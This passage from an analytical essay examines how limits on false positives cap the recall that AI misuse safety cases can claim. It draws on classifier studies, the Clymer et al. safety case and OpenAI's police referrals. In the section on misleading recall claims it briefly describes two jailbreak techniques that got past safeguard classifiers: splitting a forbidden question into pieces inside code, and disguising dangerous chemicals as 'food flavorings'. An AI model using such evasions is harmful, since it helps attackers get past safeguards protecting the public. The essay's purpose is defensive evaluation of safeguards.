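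Most outside pressure is therefore for more reporting. Inside OpenAI, according to Mint, investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. At the time, in the summer of 2025, the company typically reported about 15 to 30 cases a year. It made more than 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the two figures count the same kind of case, the annualized rate has risen more than 26-fold.

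Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the more than 200 referrals it made to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 were too many. The company published no breakdown of them, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline for comparison. Even if one in 20 of the people reported would have carried out an attack, about 190 would not have. Less is known about Anthropic. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, counts two reports to the police within six weeks and says that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them.

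OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026. A count of reports to the police would measure only how active the company had been. To show how often it reports harmless people, OpenAI would need to ask the police what they found in each case and publish how many reports the police considered unfounded.

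## How a limit on false positives caps the recall a safety case can claim

A company that bans users only on strong evidence will miss some malicious accounts that a lower threshold would have caught. How many it misses depends on how well the detector's scores separate malicious accounts from legitimate ones. In the running example, the detector catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones at a single threshold. Estimating these rates at other thresholds requires an assumption about the scores.

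Suppose legitimate accounts' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Malicious accounts' scores follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 4.37. If the detector flags every account that scores above a threshold t, then:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − 4.37)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold of 3.09 reproduces the original example. At a threshold of 4.26, the detector flags only 0.001% of legitimate accounts, but it misses nearly half of the malicious accounts because the threshold is close to their average score.

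| Threshold | False-positive rate | Legitimate accounts flagged | Malicious accounts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 99,999 | 900 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | About 10,000 | About 740 | 74% | 7% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | About 1,000 | About 540 | 54% | 35% |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | About 100 | About 350 | 35% | 78% |

These four thresholds are points on the detector's ROC curve, described earlier. Moving from the first threshold to the second spares 90,000 legitimate accounts and misses only 160 more malicious ones, whereas moving from 4.26 to 4.75 spares just 900 legitimate accounts and misses another 190 malicious ones.

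The bell curves are an assumption, and real attackers may be much harder to separate from legitimate users at the extremes. Suppose one legitimate account in 10,000 belongs to a researcher whose scores look just like an attacker's. At the lowest threshold, the detector would wrongly flag about 9,000 of these 10,000 researchers. The company might hardly notice them on top of the original 100,000 wrong flags. But if it could accept only 1,000 wrong flags, it would have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged fewer than a tenth of the researchers. The detector would then also catch fewer than a tenth of the attackers, instead of the 54% calculated from the bell curves.

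### From a limit to a threshold

A false-positive limit is a company's cap on wrongful flags or sanctions. Companies can express it in several ways, each of which implies a maximum recall on the example's curve.

| Limit | Highest false-positive rate | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 appeals from innocent users, if half of them appeal | 0.01% | 74% |
| No bans on accounts less than 4% likely to be malicious | 0.002% | 61% |
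| A list that ten reviewers can finish in a week (1,800 accounts) | 0.0012% | 56% |
| 1,000 wrongful bans | 0.001% | 54% |
| At least half of all bans correct | 0.0005% | 48% |

The 4% is the cut-off the cost rule gave for a ban when milder measures are available. If several limits apply, the strictest one sets the maximum recall. A company that wants half of its bans to be correct can't claim more than 48% recall, however many reviewers it has.

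The independent second check described earlier is another way to meet a limit on false positives. It also reduced wrong flags to about 1,000, but it left recall at 81%, compared with 54% for the higher threshold. It kept more recall because it added new information about each account, while a higher threshold only uses the existing information more cautiously. The second check loses this advantage if it repeats the detector's mistakes.

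### How Anthropic sets its thresholds

Anthropic's researchers choose thresholds to fit a limit. For the chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the classifier that reads questions and the one that reads answers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits:

- On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.
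- On single questions from WildChat, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

These limits may be reasonable for blocking an answer, but they would be far too loose for banning an account. A service that wrongly banned 0.5% of 100 million users would close half a million legitimate accounts.

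In the newer work, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for their early designs, setting the thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat. They did this before paying people to attack the systems, which makes the results more useful for a safety case because the attackers faced a system whose false positives the company had already accepted.

A rate on public conversations is only a rough guide to live traffic. Two designs with the same 0.1% setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live queries, both below the target, but one nearly twice the other. A company with a strict limit would need to check the rate on its own traffic before relying on it.

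In the 2025 work, Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of their system. They did the long human red-teaming on one version and measured the low refusal rate on another.

| Version | Refusals on live traffic | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for all weapons of mass destruction | About 44% of traffic | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks without a universal jailbreak |
| Improved version for the same weapons | About 1.74% false positives | Stopped more of the recorded attacks on the prototype than the prototype did |
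| Improved version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts |

Sharma and colleagues call the prototype's refusal rate impractically high and warn that the results for the second version may not be representative because nobody had designed attacks against it.

In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues measured how many attacks their classifiers caught at fixed false-positive limits. Recall generally rose with larger classifiers, more training data and more varied examples. A false-positive limit therefore caps recall only for a given detector, and a better detector can catch more attacks under the same limit. In the running example, 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001% would require the two bell curves to be about 5.5 standard deviations apart instead of 4.37.

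### The safety case by Clymer and colleagues

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a chosen level. The case covers only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

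Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers, whom the developer pays to evade the safeguards, then try to get answers. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as an unguarded model's. A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given amount of time. The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate how long real attackers would need.

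The "uplift model" converts that time into risk. Clymer and colleagues write Q for the number of harmful requests that a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) for the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If p is the chance of success after a given time, the model assumes that:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day. Without safeguards, this would take 20 days and give, say, a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes 60 days, the attacker reaches the same 10% only after 80 days. Many would have given up by then. The developer estimates how long attackers persist, and calculates:

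expected yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average covers all the lengths of time attackers are willing to spend. The uplift is this average for the guarded assistant minus the average for a world without the assistant.

A higher threshold affects the result by shortening the time needed for evasion. Suppose it cuts that time from 60 days to 15, so that an attacker reaches a 10% chance of success after 35 days instead of 80. If the number of people who persist halves every 30 days, nearly three times as many attackers will reach that point.

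All the inputs are uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and advise caution when a safety case depends on the model's details. They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make if a few requests could cause serious harm, because the developer could not respond in time.

### How bans enter the model

Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but leaves their accounts open and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A different red team estimates the penalty by looking for ways around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the red team can't try.

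If a ban delays an attacker by ten days and each attacker is banned at most once, the average delay is ten days multiplied by recall. It falls from 9 days at 90% recall to 3.5 days at 35%. The average is a little misleading, because at 35% recall nearly two-thirds of attackers are not delayed. The method Clymer and colleagues propose handles this well, because it adds time only for the red-teamers who would have been banned.

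Recall matters even more if the company can ban the same attacker repeatedly. Suppose attackers open a new account after each ban until one survives, and every account faces the same independent chance of a ban. With recall r, the average delay is then 10 × r / (1 − r) days. The last column of the table again assumes that half of attackers give up for every 30 days of delay.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Average delay, one ban at most | Average delay, repeated bans | Attackers who give up because of repeated bans |
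|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 days | 90 days | 65% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 7.4 days | 28 days | 37% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 5.4 days | 12 days | 19% |
| 0.0001% | 35% | 3.5 days | 5 days | 10% |

A safety case that assumed 90% recall would greatly overestimate the value of bans if the company's limit on wrongful bans allowed only 54% recall. The figures for repeated bans are also optimistic at every threshold, because an attacker can learn from each ban and behave differently on the next account.

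### Where the safety case depends on false positives

Clymer and colleagues set no limit on false positives. They worry that overly cautious evaluations could burden AI companies, but they don't estimate how much the safeguards would burden legitimate users. Three of their claims still depend on such a limit.

Claim C2.2.1.3 is that the safeguards in the test, apart from bans, are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment. Clymer and colleagues allow the two sets to differ only in how often the developer updates them to stop newly discovered jailbreaks. The claim would be false if the classifier had a lower threshold for red-teamers than for the public. A developer could make this mistake without intending to deceive, by testing a strict version before release and loosening it when users complained.

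Claim C2.2.2 is that the developer has conservatively estimated the time attackers lose to bans. The time lost to a single ban depends on how strict the identity checks are, and strict checks also exclude legitimate users who lack the right documents. If the company relaxed them, an attacker might lose one day instead of ten. The operator in the chikungunya case regained access to Claude within days. The frequency of bans matters as much as the time lost to each one. Because C2.2.1.3 explicitly leaves bans aside, C2.2.2 should also require that whenever the developer told a red-teamer it would have banned an account, it really would have done so.

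Claim C3 is that the developer will keep or improve the safeguards. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and say that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But customers who lose access to their work are highly motivated to get the safeguards weakened. They can't change a threshold themselves, but they can complain publicly or take their business elsewhere until the developer changes it.

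Official British guidance is compatible with a limit on false positives. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of a longer paper, recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Neither the summary nor the abstract of the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, mentions false positives.

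As an example of a requirement, the Institute says that safeguards must prevent people from using a model for malicious cyberattacks. A model that refused every request would meet this requirement. The simplest remedy would be to state the false-positive limit in the same step, so that a developer had to show one system met both requirements. The reassessment step could then cover relaxed thresholds as well as new jailbreaks, the Institute's example of why safeguards can become less effective.

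### Whether repeated chances make up for low recall

An attacker usually has to make many requests, which gives the detector many chances to flag one. If the detector flags 10% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 20 such requests has an 88% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.9^20).

Under the example's assumptions, scoring each request separately catches more attackers, even with a strict limit on wrongful bans. Suppose every legitimate user sends 1,000 requests, a single flag leads to a ban, and the company accepts 1,000 wrongful bans. The detector can then wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 100 million. If the two bell curves described the scores of single requests, recall on each request would be about 11%. The detector would catch about 90% of attackers who each sent 20 independent requests, compared with 54% when it scored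 each account once.

But an attacker's requests are not independent. Someone who has found a universal jailbreak will use it for every question, and a detector that missed the first request will probably miss the rest. Suppose half of attackers use a method that the detector flags 19% of the time, and the other half use one that it flags 1% of the time. Average recall per request is still 10%, but the detector now catches only about 58% of attackers within 20 requests. If it always flagged a tenth of attackers and never flagged the others, it would catch only 10% however many requests they made.

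Sharma and colleagues also assume independence in a simple model of how much their safeguards reduce the help that attackers get. In the model, a weapon requires several steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one. With ten independent steps, about 0.6% of attackers would get detailed answers for all of them. If success instead depended entirely on whether the attacker had a good jailbreak, 60% would. They present the model as an illustration, and it would be a mistake to use its result as an estimate of risk.

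False flags on innocent users also accumulate (see the earlier section on base rates). The attacker is about nine times as likely to be flagged with twenty chances as with one. A legitimate user who makes 1,000 requests is nearly a thousand times as likely to be flagged as one who makes a single request, which is why the company had to set such a strict threshold for flagging each request. Waiting for several flags before acting would do little to protect specialists whose false flags all come from the same misunderstanding.

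### Separate thresholds for blocking and banning

A company can avoid part of the problem by setting a lower threshold for blocking answers than for banning accounts. In the running example, it could withhold detailed biology answers from every account that scores above 3.09 and ban only those above 4.26. It would then restrict 90% and ban 54% of all malicious accounts.

This is a sensible arrangement, but the safety case has to include a separate claim for each sanction. If the company detects 90% of malicious accounts, it can't calculate the delay from bans as if it banned all 90%. The users behind the remaining 36% keep their accounts and can go on looking for a way past the restriction. The main red-team test should measure how long that takes, with the same restrictions in place.

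The claim about blocking matters more when a few answers could do serious harm, because by the time of a ban the attacker already has them. If an attacker needs months of help, bans are more important.

Cunningham and colleagues used separate thresholds for the small and large classifiers in their system. They set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming. A flag from the small classifier only sends the exchange to the larger one, so the system's recall cannot exceed the small classifier's recall.

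### What a recall claim has to specify

A service's recall depends on the kind of misuse, the threshold and the attacker. The table gives an example of a complete claim. It assumes that the company planted 200 test accounts and that its normal process banned 108 of them.

| Part of the claim | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of misuse | Seeking help with a biological weapon | A detector can catch most spam and still miss most weapons requests |
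| Unit | Accounts | Recall per request can differ greatly from recall per account |
| Sanction | A ban | Many flagged accounts may get only a warning |
| Threshold | The one in production | A test at a lower threshold would overstate recall |
| Time window | Within 14 days of the first harmful request | A ban after six months may come too late |
| Adversary | A novice with under $30,000 who can look for jailbreaks online | Skilled attackers are harder to catch |
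| Confidence bound | At least 48%, with 95% confidence | The observed 54% could be partly luck |
| False-positive rate at the same threshold | At most 0.0015% of legitimate accounts in the same 14 days | The company may not be able to keep the threshold otherwise |

The last line uses the total number of bans at this threshold, about 1,540 in the example, as an upper limit on the number of wrongful bans.

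The time window has to apply to false positives as well. A service with 100 million legitimate users that wrongly bans a new 0.001% of them every week will close about 52,000 legitimate accounts in a year, even though the weekly rate might seem very careful.

The confidence bound also assumes that the 200 planted accounts are independent tests. If each of ten testers ran 20 accounts and used their own favourite jailbreak on all of them, the company would have tested little more than ten methods, and the true uncertainty would be much larger.

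Some of these details already appear in proposals for common standards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside the performance of their safeguards. It also recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, because safeguards may differ between platforms. Both would be improvements, but a rate on harmless prompts mainly describes blocked answers, so a company that relies on bans would also have to publish a rate for accounts.

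### Recall claims that mislead

A company could report its best recall from one threshold and its best false-positive rate from another. In the running example, it could advertise 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.0001%, which together imply that 90% of flags are correct. Each figure is true at its own threshold, but no threshold gives both. The threshold with 90% recall has a precision of 0.9%, and the one with a false-positive rate of 0.0001% has a precision of 78% but only 35% recall.

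A summary score can hide the same problem. The most common one is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious account scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The example's detector has a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 but catches only 35% of malicious accounts at the strictest threshold in the first table.

Suppose a second detector recognises half of all attackers with certainty and gives the other half random scores. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it catches at least 50% of attackers at any false-positive limit. It would be the better detector for a company that must keep wrongful bans very rare. AUC ranks the two wrongly because nearly all of the area comes from false-positive rates the company could never accept.

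Recall on known attacks is more useful than AUC, but it can go out of date quickly. The attacks that Sharma and colleagues held back for testing included some entirely new jailbreaks, so the 95% result partly measured how well the classifier handled unfamiliar attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that could get past classifiers of the same design. One splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example across a computer program, and asks the model to put them back together. The other has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

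These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. A safety case could reasonably count this loss as a further obstacle for attackers. Relying on it heavily would be risky, because the loss varied widely between the two attacks and someone may find a third that reduces capability less.

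Tuning a system on the attacks used to test it makes the problem worse. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that stopped the most attacks in the test set. The effect was probably small for the best pair, because equal weights did almost as well. They also later had people attack the finished system. Without that test, the results on the recorded attacks would have overstated how well the system worked.

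### When the company changes the threshold

Suppose the example company uses a threshold of 4.26 and claims in its safety case that it bans at least 48% of malicious accounts. After complaints about wrongful bans, it raises the threshold to 4.75. Wrongful bans fall from about 1,000 to 100, but recall falls to 35%, which makes the claim false. The average delay from repeated bans also falls, from about 12 days to 5.

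The company therefore has to revise the case before it makes the change. It should repeat the red-team test at the new threshold and recalculate the risk. If the risk is still acceptable, the company can make the change with a weaker claim about bans. Otherwise, it has to find another safeguard or accept more wrongful bans.

Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to respond when an evaluation predicts too much risk. They justify this with a simulation in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The delay makes sense for an attack that nobody expected, but it is a weak justification for testing late when the developer chooses the date of the change.

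Small changes need the same treatment because they add up. If the company halved the false-positive rate four times, starting from 0.001%, each step would reduce recall by only five or six percentage points, but together they would reduce it from 54% to 32%.

A developer can respond to complaints about false positives without lowering recall. When OpenAI's engineer promised a fix for wrongly blocked reverse engineering, he didn't say what it would be. Retraining the classifier to recognise permitted work could reduce false positives without causing it to miss more attacks, but if OpenAI exempted reverse engineering altogether, attackers could disguise their requests as that kind of work. After either change, the old recall figure would no longer apply to the system in use.

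Retraining can shift the trade-off between recall and false positives even when the developer doesn't intend it to. The developer in the example safety case retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A retrained classifier may give legitimate accounts higher scores, so the same threshold can produce more wrongful bans. If the developer then raises the threshold to get back to its false positive limit, it may miss older attacks that it used to catch.

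Companies seem to change their safeguards often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence of such changes, though some of the variation could come from randomness in the models' answers.

A company may also temporarily lower its threshold, for example after someone publishes a dangerous jailbreak. This will raise recall but also cause more wrongful bans, and the company may have to reverse the change once complaints and appeals accumulate. Its safety case should count the extra recall only for as long as the company is willing to accept those bans.
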